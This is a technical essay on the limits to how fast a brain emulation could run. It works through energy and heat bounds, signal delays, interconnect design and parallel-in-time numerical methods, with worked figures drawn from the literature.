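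He quantified the trade-off between speed and heat in a later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* A solid ball of quantum-dot circuits running at full speed, and cooled only by radiation from its surface, would melt if its radius exceeded about 470 metres. Slowing the circuits to 3 per cent of full speed cuts their heat output a thousandfold, allowing a radius of 470 km. The larger ball would do about 30 million times as much computing in total, but signal delays would make it poorly suited to running a single fast mind. Light needs 0.04 s to cross a sphere 6,000 km in radius, for example, so the whole sphere can synchronise only about 25 times a second. An emulation spread across it that exchanged spikes every 0.1 ms of brain time would run 400 times slower than real time.

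Known circuits lose more energy when they run faster, but this may not be a law of nature. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) that he knew of no fundamental limit on the trade-off between speed and energy loss, although one might exist. He pointed to signals that travel with very little loss, either by inertia at the speed of light or as packets of magnetic flux through superconductors. The closest working examples at the time were simple oscillators. Frank estimated that research on reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing.

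Wolpert doubted that reversible logic saves anything if the machine will be reused, because clearing it for the next job means erasing the stored history and the old input. Riedel was sceptical of such objections because in most interesting computations the intermediate results take up far more memory than the input and output, and Bennett's method clears them without erasure.

An emulation must also use some energy that Bennett's method cannot save, because brains forget. If two different past states lead to the same present state, the computer cannot run backwards from the present to recover the right one, so it has to erase the difference. On Sandberg's estimate of 10¹¹ bits a second, this erasure takes only 0.29 mW at 1,000,000×. Correcting errors also takes energy. By Reilly and Lloyd's formula, an error rate of ε per operation produces about ε log₂(1/ε) bits of disorder that the machine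 must expel. For 10²⁰ operations and one error in ten billion, that is 3 × 10¹¹ bits per second of brain time, or about 1 mW at 1,000,000×. If errors are rare, the losses in the circuits matter far more than the energy used for erasure or error correction.

### How close the brain is to the limits

If the brain already computed about as efficiently as physics allows, a fast emulation could not use much less energy per thought than a person does. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay written for a debate about how far AI hardware could improve, argues that this is roughly the case. Cannell estimates that the brain computes on about 10 W and that this is within about a factor of ten of the thermodynamic minimum for a device of its size. His estimate has three parts:

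- Reliability: kT ln 2, about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), is enough only for a bit that comes out wrong half the time or takes forever to switch. A fast and dependable bit needs nearer 1 eV.
- Wiring: moving a bit costs up to about 1 eV per nanometre of wire, so the brain's wiring needs about 1 W.
- Synapses: a synapse does the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication in analog form, which takes about 100,000 charge carriers. All the brain's synapses together need 0.1 to 1 W.

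Cannell then estimates how much power a brain-like machine of the same efficiency would need to run faster. He takes the brain's rate as 1 kHz. Running a thousand times faster would take 10 kW, and a million times faster would take 10 MW. At 10 MW, a machine the size of a brain would be much hotter than the surface of the Sun.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, disputes each part of Cannell's estimate. Storing a dependable bit may need 1 eV, but the machine can recover most of that energy and has to lose only kT ln 2 when it erases the bit. Physics doesn't require multiplication to be analog, and the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is less than 0.32 eV, compared with Cannell's figure of about 6,000 eV. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its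 data any distance without using energy.

Cannell answered that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, the kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. That settles much of the disagreement. The reply to Cannell is right about what thermodynamics requires, and his figures are better read as an engineering estimate for ordinary circuits.

In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted even the narrower claim. Each spike that crosses a synapse involves around 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions flowing through the membrane, all of which the cell then has to pump back. Yudkowsky did not see how a process with so many irreversible steps could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse stores a connection strength, multiplies by it and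 updates it, and that an analog device needs many particles to do this precisely. Yudkowsky answered that this did not explain a 10,000-fold redundancy.

The experts Open Philanthropy consulted also gave Cannell's view little support. Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. Much of the brain's energy goes to keeping cells alive, and some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Wolpert expected neurons to be far less efficient than ribosomes, which build proteins and come within about two orders of magnitude of the limit, but he said he did not know. Frank described most biological signalling, including the firing of neurons, as highly dissipative.

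Much of the dispute is over what counts as computation, as two calculations in Sandberg's essay show. If the brain computes only one yes-or-no decision per spike, it uses about 10¹¹ times the minimum energy required. If every synapse does as much arithmetic as a Hodgkin-Huxley model, the brain uses only enough energy to erase fewer than twenty bits per arithmetic operation, which leaves almost no room for greater efficiency.

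The answer matters less for the speed of emulations than the length of the argument suggests. Cannell's own figures allow an emulation to run at 1,000,000× real time on 10 MW, which a single data centre can supply. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who joined the prize discussion, pointed out that a machine using a thousand times the brain's power would still cost less in electricity per hour than his local minimum wage. On irreversible hardware that uses a fixed amount of energy per operation, the electricity for each subjective hour of thinking would also cost less than that wage at any speed.

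### What the bounds exclude

The limits on heat exclude some combinations of detail, speed and power. The roadmap's level 9, which tracks the states of protein complexes, takes 10³⁰ operations per second of brain time. If each operation erased one bit, the emulation would need 2.9 GW in real time and 2.9 TW at 1,000×, nearly as much as the world's power stations generate. Level 10, which tracks single molecules, would need more than 100,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, even in real time. Only a reversible machine could use less power than this.

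An irreversible machine's speed and power together limit how many bits the emulation can erase per second of brain time. At a billion times real time on 100 MW, it would have to erase fewer than 3.5 × 10¹⁹. That may be possible for a model made of simple neurons, but not for one that follows the chemistry inside each cell.

For simpler models, these limits don't rule out speed factors of a million or more, partly because the calculations assume perfect devices and partly because most of the limits count total operations and ignore their order. The order matters in Lloyd's ultimate laptop, which performs its 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second almost entirely in parallel. Each bit can flip about ten billion times before a signal from one side reaches the other. Light takes 0.33 nanoseconds to cross the laptop's 10 cm, so an emulation that filled it and had to send spikes from one side to the other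 after every 0.1 ms timestep could run no faster than 300,000 times real time.

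## Limits derived from signal delays and the speed of light

The reasoning that caps Lloyd's laptop at 300,000× applies to any computer. In the brain, a spike takes time to reach its target. An emulation has to carry the same spike across the machine before it simulates the spike's arrival. Its top speed therefore depends on the biological delay and the distance between the two neurons in the machine.

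### How delays let processors work alone

A spike takes at least the minimum synaptic delay to affect another neuron, so each processor can simulate that much biological time before it needs spikes from the other processors.

NEST, an open-source simulator used by neuroscientists, relies on the signal delays between neurons. Its processors exchange spikes once per interval equal to the shortest delay in the network, then advance their neurons by that amount of simulated time before the next exchange (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021, *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*).

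The processors can therefore exchange spikes less often than they update neurons. *Efficient Communication in Distributed Simulations of Spiking Neuronal Networks With Gap Junctions* (Jordan, Helias and colleagues, 2020) gives typical values of 0.1 ms for the timestep and 1 ms between exchanges. Exchanging spikes only every ten steps eliminates nine out of ten messages and lets a processor keep one neuron's data in fast memory for all ten steps.

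The cortical microcircuit model has a minimum delay of 0.1 ms, slightly shorter than the minimum in real neurons. According to *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling*, crossing a mammalian synapse at body temperature takes 0.15 to 0.5 ms, and travel along the axon adds to that.

### The bound

For each minimum delay of biological time, the machine has to compute the neurons and then communicate their spikes. If these take T_comp and T_comm of outside time, then

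speed factor ≤ minimum delay / (T_comp + T_comm)

Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, divided the run time of their simulations in the same way. For n processor cores, one version of their formula is

T = α/n + β⌈log₂ n⌉ + γ(n − 1)/n

The first term, for computation, is the only one that shrinks as n grows; the other two are for communication. Lengthening the synaptic delays in a test network from 0.2 ms towards 20 ms let the simulation make better use of extra cores, because the cores had to communicate less often.

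Infinitely fast processors would reduce T_comp to zero, but T_comm can never be shorter than the time a signal needs to cross the machine. Take a machine 30 m across. (How small a machine can be depends largely on how it sheds heat.) Signals in optical fibre travel at about 2 × 10⁸ m/s, two-thirds of the speed of light, and cross it in 150 ns. If any two neurons may have a link with a delay of 0.1 ms, wherever they are in the machine, then

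speed factor ≤ 0.1 ms / 150 ns ≈ 670

A real-time emulation could run on a machine 20 km across with the same delay, so the speed of light hardly constrains it.

The assumption that any pair may have the shortest delay is too strict for a brain, where only close neighbours do. Suppose instead that delay grows with distance and that the machine is a scale model of the brain, with neurons in the same relative positions. The fastest fibres in white matter, the tissue that contains the brain's long-range wiring, carry spikes at about 60 m/s. For a brain 0.15 m across and machine signals at 1.5 × 10⁸ m/s, the speed Hanson assumed for circuit boards:

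- delay across the brain: 0.15 m / 60 m/s = 2.5 ms
- delay across the machine: 30 m / (1.5 × 10⁸ m/s) = 200 ns
- speed factor ≤ 2.5 ms / 200 ns = 12,500

This is the signal-speed ratio from Hanson's *Scales* applied to a larger machine. The machine's signals are 2.5 million times faster than the spikes, but they have 200 times as far to go. Both ceilings fall in proportion to the machine's width:

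| Width of machine | Any pair may have a 0.1 ms delay | Laid out like the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m | 130,000× | 2,500,000× |
| 3 m | 6,700× | 125,000× |
| 30 m | 670× | 12,500× |
| 300 m | 67× | 1,250× |

The two columns use slightly different signal speeds. At 1.5 × 10⁸ m/s, the 670× figure would be 500×, so layout alone accounts for a factor of 25, the ratio of 2.5 ms to 0.1 ms.

### Why layout matters so much

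The bound applies to each linked pair of neurons. The speed factor cannot exceed the biological delay between them divided by the time a signal takes to travel between their locations in the machine. At 12,500×, 0.1 ms of brain time lasts 8 ns, in which a machine signal covers 1.2 m, so two neurons with a 0.1 ms delay must be within 1.2 m of each other. A machine that keeps the brain's layout at 200 times its size meets this condition, because even the fastest fibre carries a spike only 6 mm in 0.1 ms, and 6 mm of brain becomes 1.2 m of machine. If a designer put one such pair at opposite ends of the machine and every processor had to stay in step, the whole emulation would slow to 500×.

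Ordinary simulators don't preserve the brain's spatial layout. Pronold and colleagues describe networks whose neurons NEST assigns to processors in turn. This gives each processor an equal share of the work but scatters neighbouring neurons across the machine. Simulators that treat local and long-range connections differently are recent. The brain may have evolved under a similar constraint, since *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* explains the separation of local wiring from long fibres as a design that minimises conduction delays.

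The 12,500× ceiling also depends on how fast spikes travel. *Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* (2008), which compared mammals from shrews to whales, reports that the fastest axons take 1 to 5 ms to cross the neocortex. For a 30 m machine, this gives a ceiling of 5,000× to 25,000×. Most human fibres are much slower. In *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured four major fibre bundles in 17 people with implanted electrodes and found mainly slow connections and a few fast ones. If no fibre exceeded 6 m/s, the top of the typical range that van Blooijs and colleagues measured in adults, the ceiling would be 125,000×. But an exact emulation has to deliver every spike on time, so the rare fast fibres set the limit.

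Delay does not grow steadily with distance either. Van Blooijs and colleagues also measured U-fibres, which link neighbouring folds of the cortex, and found speeds of only about 2 to 3 m/s. Signals took 20 to 30 ms to cross these short links, as long as they took over many of the long ones. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* reports that short fibres have thinner axons and less myelin, which may be one reason. *Whole-Brain Propagation Delays in Multiple Sclerosis, a Combined Tractography-Magnetoencephalography Study* likewise found that delays in healthy people did not increase with tract length, because speeds ranged from about 3 to 60 m/s. This makes the designer's task easier, because slow short-range fibres leave time to spare and the tightest deadlines fall on the longest and fastest fibres.

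A good layout adds little speed if computation is slow. Suppose each 0.1 ms timestep takes 0.5 µs to compute. With neurons placed at random, the 150 ns crossing lengthens each step to 0.65 µs, so the emulation runs at about 150× real time. With a brain-like layout, the machine computes 25 steps in 12.5 µs for every 200 ns crossing and reaches about 200×, even if messages between neighbours take no time. The layout's advantage therefore falls from a factor of 25 to about 1.3.

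### A design for a billion neurons at 100×

In *Communication Architecture Enabling 100x Accelerated Simulation of Biological Neural Networks*, Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2020) worked out the requirements for simulating a billion neurons, with 10,000 synapses each, at 100× real time so that neuroscientists could study slow learning. With a timestep of 0.1 ms, the machine has 1 µs to compute and communicate each step. They also required the simulation to give the same result every time, so no spike may arrive late.

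The design divides the neurons among a million nodes, small computers that each simulate 1,000 neurons from one square patch of cortex. Neighbouring patches go to neighbouring nodes. In the model of the brain's wiring, each neuron has 40 per cent of its targets within 0.5 mm, 20 per cent in three clusters up to about 8 mm away, and 40 per cent farther away, reached through white matter. Every neuron fires ten times a second, a deliberately high rate.

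At the density of human cortex, 1,000 neurons occupy a patch 0.114 mm wide. A spike in white matter at 60 m/s covers 6 mm in one timestep, or about 53 patches. In a mesh, where each node has links only to its nearest neighbours, the corresponding message must therefore make 53 hops in each step:

1 µs / 53 hops ≈ 19 ns per hop

Kauth and colleagues estimated that even a purpose-built chip would need about 100 ns per hop. The 53 hops would then take 5.3 µs, which would limit the simulation to about 19× real time even if computing took no time. Most of the 100 ns is spent processing the message inside each chip, and the signal takes less than 1 ns to travel between neighbouring nodes. If the nodes were 10 cm apart, light-speed delays alone would allow about 3,800×.

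The proposed solution is to add long links that skip over intermediate nodes. In the best version, each node has 32 links, running in eight directions to the nodes 1, 3, 11 and 31 places away. A message for a distant patch takes a few long hops and then some short ones. This cuts the requirement from about 50 hops per step to two. Grey matter also requires roughly two hops per step, because a spike travelling at 2.2 m/s, the paper's upper figure for unmyelinated axons, crosses about two patches in that time.

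The network also has to carry enough data. If every spike went to every node, each node would have to handle 128 terabits a second. Sending each spike only to the nodes that need it, along shared routes that branch as late as possible, would reduce this to 1.3 terabits. However, this requires large routing tables that must change as the emulated brain learns. Kauth and colleagues propose a compromise that needs no tables. A node first broadcasts its spikes over the long links to evenly spaced nodes, which then pass them to nearby targets. With an extra broadcast to everything within 1.5 mm, each node handles 2.3 terabits a second.

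The design was tested in a detailed software model. Two hops of 100 ns each would permit almost 500 times real time if the nodes did nothing else. The speed fell to 81× when 500 ns of each step was reserved for computing and the total bandwidth of 2.3 terabits a second was divided among the 32 cables, giving each 72 gigabits a second. Raising each cable to 92.5 gigabits a second restored the speed to 100×. With about 50 per cent more bandwidth than that, the design reached 100× even with hops of 200 ns.

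Kauth and colleagues concluded that off-the-shelf parts could already meet these requirements, but their measurements don't fully support this. The circuit board they tested took 140 ns per hop at 6 gigabits a second, and its links could carry at most 13.1 gigabits a second, a seventh of what the 100× design needs with 100 ns hops. The study also leaves out the time each node spends fetching synapses from memory. It does show that a wiring pattern suited to the brain's layout can remove most of the delay between distant nodes, leaving bandwidth and computing as the tighter constraints.

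### Connections without a delay

Some neurons also have direct electrical connections called gap junctions, channels through the membranes of two touching cells. Current flows through them in proportion to the voltage difference:

I = g(V₁ − V₂)

where g is the strength of the connection. Jordan and colleagues cite an estimate of about 60 such connections per cell, mostly between inhibitory neurons of the same type and no more than 0.5 mm apart. The current responds to both voltages at once, so there is no delay for a simulator to exploit. Since each cell's partners have partners of their own, the equations for almost all the neurons in a local network may merge into one large system.

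The simplest approach is to share voltages at the start of each timestep and hold them constant until the next one. *Using ODE waveform-relaxation methods to efficiently include gap junctions* (Bolten and Hahne, 2021) tested this with two identical neurons joined by a gap junction. Their voltages should always match, so no current should flow between them. But each neuron's voltage changed during the timestep while its copy of the other's stayed fixed, which produced a false current. With 0.1 ms steps, the spikes had shifted noticeably after one second of biological time. Acceptable accuracy required steps of 0.001 ms, even with a correction that predicted the shape of each spike. Exchanging voltages that often across the 30 m machine would limit the emulation to about 7× real time.

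Bolten and Hahne instead used waveform relaxation, a method that engineers developed in the early 1980s to simulate large electric circuits. It works in rounds:

1. The simulator guesses each neuron's voltage over a short interval.
2. Each processor computes its neurons over that interval, using the guesses for their partners.
3. The processors exchange the resulting voltage curves, which replace the guesses.
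4. They repeat the calculation until the curves stop changing by more than a set tolerance.

The error shrinks quickly. After m rounds over an interval of length T, it is at most

e^(K₁T) × (K₂T)^m / m!

times the error of the first guess. K₁ measures how strongly a neuron's own state affects its rate of change, and K₂ how strongly its partners' states do. The factorial eventually outgrows everything else, but a longer interval takes more rounds.

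Bolten and Hahne compared iterating over each 0.1 ms step with iterating over the full minimum delay of 1 ms. The longer interval needed 1.7 times as many rounds but covered ten steps at once, so the number of exchanges fell about sixfold. On a supercomputer, this saved time when the simulation used 64 or more compute nodes. With fewer nodes, messages took so little time that the extra computing cancelled the gain.

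Every round adds another exchange, so the bound becomes

speed factor ≤ T / (m × (T_comp + T_comm))

Jordan and colleagues allowed up to five rounds. With T at 0.1 ms and neurons placed at random in the 30 m machine, five rounds lower the maximum speedup from 670× to about 130×. A brain-like layout almost eliminates this slowdown, because partner neurons 0.5 mm apart in the brain are 10 cm apart in the machine. Signals cover that distance in 0.7 ns, so five rounds would still allow 30,000×. If each hop took 100 ns, the limit would fall to 200×. Bolten and Hahne's method also continues until every neuron has met the tolerance, and checking this across the whole machine after each round would limit the speedup to 100×. They suggest replacing the global test with a more tailored one.

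Good routing also helps. Jordan and colleagues made a simulation of about 600,000 neurons and 36 million gap junctions more than 20 times faster by sending voltages only to the processors that used them. Earlier versions of NEST sent every voltage to every processor.

Neurons also influence one another through the electric fields their currents create in the surrounding fluid, an effect called ephaptic coupling. These fields act on nearby cells with practically no delay, so a simulation that included them would need very short steps or the same kind of iteration. They weaken with distance, which is another reason to simulate neighbouring neurons close together in the machine. It is unknown whether an emulation has to include them.

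### What the bounds assume

Processors can often keep computing while messages travel, although adding T_comp to T_comm assumes that they stop. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, describe MONET, a simulator that exchanges spikes every half minimum delay, so that spikes from one half travel while the processors compute the next. *CerebroSim* (2026), a simulator for networks of 100 trillion synapses, also uses biological delays to hide communication time. This overlap helps only if the minimum delay spans several timesteps. In the microcircuit it spans one, so the next step cannot begin until the spikes have arrived. Overlap does not change the ceilings of 670× and 12,500×, because they already treat computing as instantaneous.

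A single exchange interval for the whole network is also stricter than necessary. Magalhães, Sterling and colleagues (2019), in *Fully-Asynchronous Cache-Efficient Simulation of Detailed Neural Networks*, examined a model of rodent cortex with 219,247 neurons and found that only about 0.13 per cent of its synapses had the minimum delay of 0.1 ms, yet these synapses set the exchange interval for the whole network. They instead let each neuron advance as far as its own inputs allowed. Distributed runs finished roughly 15 to 40 per cent sooner, partly because the processors made better use of fast memory.

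With separate clocks, loops of connections set the limit. If spikes take 1 ms from A to B and 5 ms from B to A, the loop takes 6 ms of biological time. If each message takes 150 ns, the machine needs 300 ns for the loop and could run at up to 20,000×, whereas a shared interval of 1 ms would limit it to 6,700×. Separate clocks give no gain when the delays are equally short in both directions.

Both ceilings also assume that a processor waits for its messages. Feng and colleagues' simulator lets processors run ahead and correct their mistakes. It saves each neuron's state at every step. When a spike arrives late, the simulator returns the receiving neuron to its state at the moment the spike should have taken effect and recomputes from there. If the neuron now fires at different times, the simulator sends the missing spikes and "anti-spikes" that cancel the wrong ones. All the processors synchronise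 every 20 steps, whatever the minimum delay.

On a model of the marmoset brain with 9.7 million neurons, running ahead on guesses about incoming spikes was up to 1.4 times faster than the original simulator. Windows longer than 20 steps required more corrections and gave little or no further speedup. These runs were slower than real time, so they do not test the method near the light-speed limit. Running ahead can beat that limit only while the guesses are right, because when a late spike changes whether a neuron fires, the correct result still has to wait for the message.

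The last assumption is that every spike must arrive exactly on time. Kauth and colleagues note that some existing machines tolerate late or lost spikes. A machine that delivers spikes late in effect simulates a brain with longer delays, and nobody knows how much extra delay a person's mind could tolerate. When Zenke and Gerstner raised the delay in a network of 4,000 neurons from 0.8 ms to 20 ms, its overall activity looked much the same, although they doubted that such long delays were realistic. Similar firing statistics also do not guarantee the same thoughts or memories. If an emulation could add even 0.4 ms to every delay, the 670× ceiling would rise to about 3,300×.

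## Whether the timesteps of a simulation can be computed in parallel

The speed limits set by signal delay are based on the assumption that the machine simulates brain time in order, finishing one exchange of spikes before starting the next stretch. If a machine could compute thousands of timesteps at once, that assumption would not hold, and extra processors would keep adding speed even after each step took as little time to compute as the hardware allows.

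The update rule of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron shows why this is hard. With the resting voltage set to zero, the voltage v at step n + 1 is

- ρ·v(n) + input(n + 1), if v(n) was below the threshold
- input(n + 1), if v(n) had reached the threshold and the neuron reset

where ρ is the fraction of the voltage that survives one step. To choose between the two lines the computer needs v(n), which depends on v(n − 1), and so on back to the start. In a network, the input also depends on which other neurons fired earlier. As *Accelerating SNN Training with Stochastic Parallelizable Spiking Neurons* (2023) points out, only linear systems can be parallelised over time directly, and the threshold makes this one nonlinear. At 0.1 ms per step, one second of brain activity is a chain of 10,000 steps.

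### What sets the length of a step

Numerical stability is one limit on the length of a timestep. The simplest way to advance an equation such as dV/dt = −V/τ is to multiply V's current rate of change by the timestep dt and add the result to V. Each step then multiplies V by 1 − dt/τ. If dt is more than 2τ, this factor is below −1, and the computed voltage swings more and more widely instead of decaying. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations are stiff, meaning that they mix very fast processes with slow ones, so the fastest process limits the step even when little is happening. Detailed models therefore need shorter steps than point neurons. Magalhães and colleagues used steps of 0.025 ms, short enough to follow the fast potassium channels. At 1,000× real time, each such step must finish in 25 ns, or 75 cycles of a 3 GHz clock.

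The other limit is the accuracy of spike times. A program that records each spike at the end of its timestep makes an error proportional to the timestep, according to *Library-based Fast Algorithm for Simulating the Hodgkin-Huxley Neuronal Networks* (2021). Long steps can also lose the order of spikes. In an example from *Bullet Trains* (Morrill, Pehle and Zador, 2026), spikes at 2.1 and 2.7 ms both round to 3 ms. Order matters for learning because some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired first. Sandberg and Bostrom put the precision of this effect at under 5 ms.

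### Longer steps and fewer steps

Some techniques relax these limits. For linear neurons, a formula gives the voltage at any later time until the next input or spike, so numerical stability no longer restricts the step size. Interpolation can then estimate when each spike occurs within its step.

Implicit methods deal with stiffness by calculating the rate of change from the voltage at the end of the step, which is still unknown and has to be solved for. In the example above, each step divides V by 1 + dt/τ, so the voltage decays however long the step is. But each step requires solving simultaneous equations for all the compartments of a neuron. Long steps can also be inaccurate even when they are stable. A spike lasts about a millisecond, and a step of that length would miss its shape.

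Event-driven simulation has no fixed timestep. Of the roadmap's formulas for the amount of computation, only the time-driven one contains the timestep, dt. Shortening dt from 0.1 to 0.01 ms raises the time-driven requirement from 10,000 to 100,000 updates per neuron per second, while event-driven simulation still needs 10,000. This advantage depends on low firing rates, because a neuron with p synapses that each receive F spikes a second gets an input every 1/(F·p) seconds on average. With 10,000 synapses, that interval is 0.1 ms at one spike a second and 0.01 ms at ten. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron gains less because no formula gives its state between inputs, so the computer still has to integrate the equations.

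All three techniques leave the chain of cause and effect intact. A spike can make another neuron fire, which can make a third fire, and each link takes at least the minimum synaptic delay. A second of brain activity can therefore contain a chain of 10,000 links if that delay is 0.1 ms, or 1,000 if it is 1 ms.

### Parareal: a cheap guess and parallel corrections

Parallel-in-time methods guess the later states and then correct the guesses. The best known is parareal, which Jacques-Louis Lions, Yvon Maday and Gabriel Turinici published in 2001. It divides the simulated period into N intervals and uses two solvers, an accurate one, F, and a cheap one, G, which might take longer steps or use a simpler model:

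1. G runs through all the intervals in order and gives a rough state at the start of each.
2. F runs on every interval at once, each time from the rough starting state.
3. G runs through the intervals in order again, and the program adds the difference between F and G from the previous round as a correction.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the states stop changing.

If U(n, k) is the state at the start of interval n after k rounds, the correction is

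U(n+1, k+1) = F(U(n, k)) + G(U(n, k+1)) − G(U(n, k))

Each round of parareal makes at least one more interval exact, so it reproduces the serial result of F after at most N rounds. Running all N rounds takes longer than the serial run. Parareal saves time only if it needs far fewer rounds than there are intervals, as *Parallel-in-Time Solutions with Random Projection Neural Networks* (2024) notes.

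Suppose that F takes 1 ms to compute 10 ms of brain activity, a speed factor of 10×, and that G is 50 times cheaper. For one second of activity in 100 intervals, the first sweep of G takes 2 ms. Each round adds 1 ms for F, running on 100 sets of processors, and 2 ms for G. Ignoring communication:

| Rounds | Outside time | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Serial run | 100 ms | 10× |
| 3 | 11 ms | 91× |
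| 10 | 32 ms | 31× |
| 30 | 92 ms | 11× |
| 100 | 302 ms | 3.3× |

Even with three rounds, a hundred times the hardware gives only nine times the speed.

Researchers have tried parareal on the FitzHugh-Nagumo equations, a two-variable simplification of a nerve membrane that can describe a pulse travelling along an axon. *Projection-Based Parareal for Nonlinear Initial-Value Problems* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of two parareal variants after one round on a 64-variable version of the equations, but did not measure running time. *Nearest Neighbors GParareal* (2024) timed several variants on a two-dimensional version. One variant, which learns its corrections from earlier rounds, did not finish within 48 hours when the simulated period was divided into 256 or 512 intervals. These equations are a much easier test than a brain because they describe a smooth sheet or fibre,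 with no synapses, delays or resets.

### Newton's method and the parallel scan

A newer family of methods does without the cheap solver. Two groups developed it independently for artificial neural networks, under the names DEER and DeepPCR. The program guesses the whole trajectory, then replaces each step of the model by a straight-line approximation around the guess:

new s(t) = f(old s(t−1)) + J(t) × [new s(t−1) − old s(t−1)]

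Here s is the state, f is one step of the model and J is the slope of f at the guess. This is Newton's method applied to all the timesteps at once. Each step of the new trajectory still depends on the one before, but the steps are now linear, so they can be merged. Applying a₁s + b₁ and then a₂s + b₂ is the same as applying the single step a₂a₁s + (a₂b₁ + b₂). An algorithm called a parallel scan merges neighbouring steps, then merges the results in pairs, and so on, covering 10,000 steps in about 14 rounds. The program then repeats this with the new trajectory as its guess.

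For a network, J is a matrix with an entry for each neuron's effect on every other neuron. The cortical microcircuit has 77,000 neurons, so a full matrix has about 6 billion entries. At four bytes each, they take 24 gigabytes per timestep and 240 terabytes for a second of activity, not counting spikes in transit. Most entries start at zero because most pairs of neurons have no direct connection, but merging timesteps makes them nonzero. In 2024, Gonzalez and others introduced versions that approximate J, which need less memory and computation per iteration but more iterations.

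Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, worked out when the method converges quickly. The answer depends on the system's largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, which measures how fast a tiny error grows:

error after time t ≈ e^(λt) × initial error

If λ is negative, errors die out and the system is predictable. Given enough processors, the time needed for T steps grows only as (log T)². If λ is positive, the system is chaotic. A small mistake near the start makes everything later wrong but barely violates the equations at any one step, so the algorithm gets almost no information about how to correct it.

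The experiments matched the theory. In a family of recurrent networks, the number of iterations rose sharply as λ crossed zero. On an H100 graphics processor, the parallel method was about ten times faster than serial computation for predictable networks and about ten times slower for chaotic ones. A simulation of the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos, needed 30,000 iterations for 30,000 timesteps. A stable companion system, which continually adjusted towards measurements of the Lorenz system, needed only three iterations. The method still worked well despite brief unstable episodes if the system was predictable on average.

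Chaos does not rule out parallelism over short periods. *Multigrid Reduction in Time for Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Vargas, Falgout and colleagues, 2022) tested a method equivalent to parareal on the Lorenz system. It measured the simulated period in Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow tenfold. The paper's improved version of the method uses a better coarse solver and corrects how that solver amplifies errors.

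| Period, in Lyapunov times | Iterations, standard method | Iterations, improved method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 17 | 4 |
| 8 | 64 | 5 |
| 10 | more than 100 | 5 |
| 12 | more than 100 | 48 |

An emulation could in principle simulate brain activity in successive windows of a few Lyapunov times each. If errors in a brain grew tenfold every 20 ms, six Lyapunov times would be 120 ms, or 1,200 timesteps. At 17 iterations per window, the speedup could be at most about 70-fold (1,200/17), before counting the time for the sweeps that take little computation. A brain model might need far more iterations than a system with three variables.

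For larger systems, Vargas and colleagues saved memory by correcting only the directions in which errors grow, and obtained what they believed to be the first parallel-in-time speedup on a chaotic problem. This works well if there are few such directions. They cite a simulation of airflow around a wing, which has about a million variables but at most five such directions.

### Whether brains are chaotic

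Most models of cortex are chaotic, but this depends on how the model neurons fire. An early theory of networks of simple on-off neurons gave an infinite Lyapunov exponent. Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, found strong but finite chaos in networks of theta neurons, whose voltage rises smoothly into a spike. *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) found that leaky integrate-and-fire networks had only negative exponents, apart from the zero exponent for a shift in time, even though their activity looked just as irregular.

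Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, connected these results with a neuron model in which they could adjust how sharply a spike begins. As they made the onset sharper, λ first rose and then fell, and beyond a critical sharpness the chaos disappeared. Just below the critical sharpness, the networks spent long periods close to stability, interrupted by short bursts of chaos that involved few neurons. Engelken and colleagues think real cortical neurons operate in this regime.

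Two of their findings count against parallel-in-time emulation. First, the critical sharpness grows with the square root of the number of neurons. If the brain were one large random network, going from 10,000 neurons to 86 billion would raise it by a factor of about 2,900. With strong enough excitation, the networks stayed chaotic at any sharpness. Second, the total rate at which chaos generates new information grew in proportion to network size, which suggests that a brain has very many unstable directions. If there were one for every hundred neurons, a correction of the kind Vargas and colleagues used would have to track 860 million directions.

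Recordings of spike statistics cannot easily show whether brain networks are chaotic, because firing rates and irregularity barely changed as the simulated networks moved from chaos to stability. More detailed models point towards chaos. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2018), in *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability*, started simulations of neocortical tissue from identical states and found that any noise or small disturbance made them diverge. Strong input from the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals, could still produce reliable spikes, and *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* reports millisecond precision. This input resembles the measurements that kept the companion system on track. But it only partly suppressed the chaos, since activity during stimulation diverged about as fast as spontaneous activity.

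### What spikes do to these methods

The theory of Gonzalez and colleagues assumes that the slope J changes smoothly with the state. A threshold violates this assumption, because the slope just below it doesn't reflect the spike and reset that a slightly higher voltage would trigger. Negative exponents are also less reassuring than they look, because they describe vanishingly small errors, whereas a guessed trajectory contains missing and surplus spikes. Integrate-and-fire networks can thus be stable but have jumps, while models with smooth spikes avoid the jumps but tend to be chaotic.

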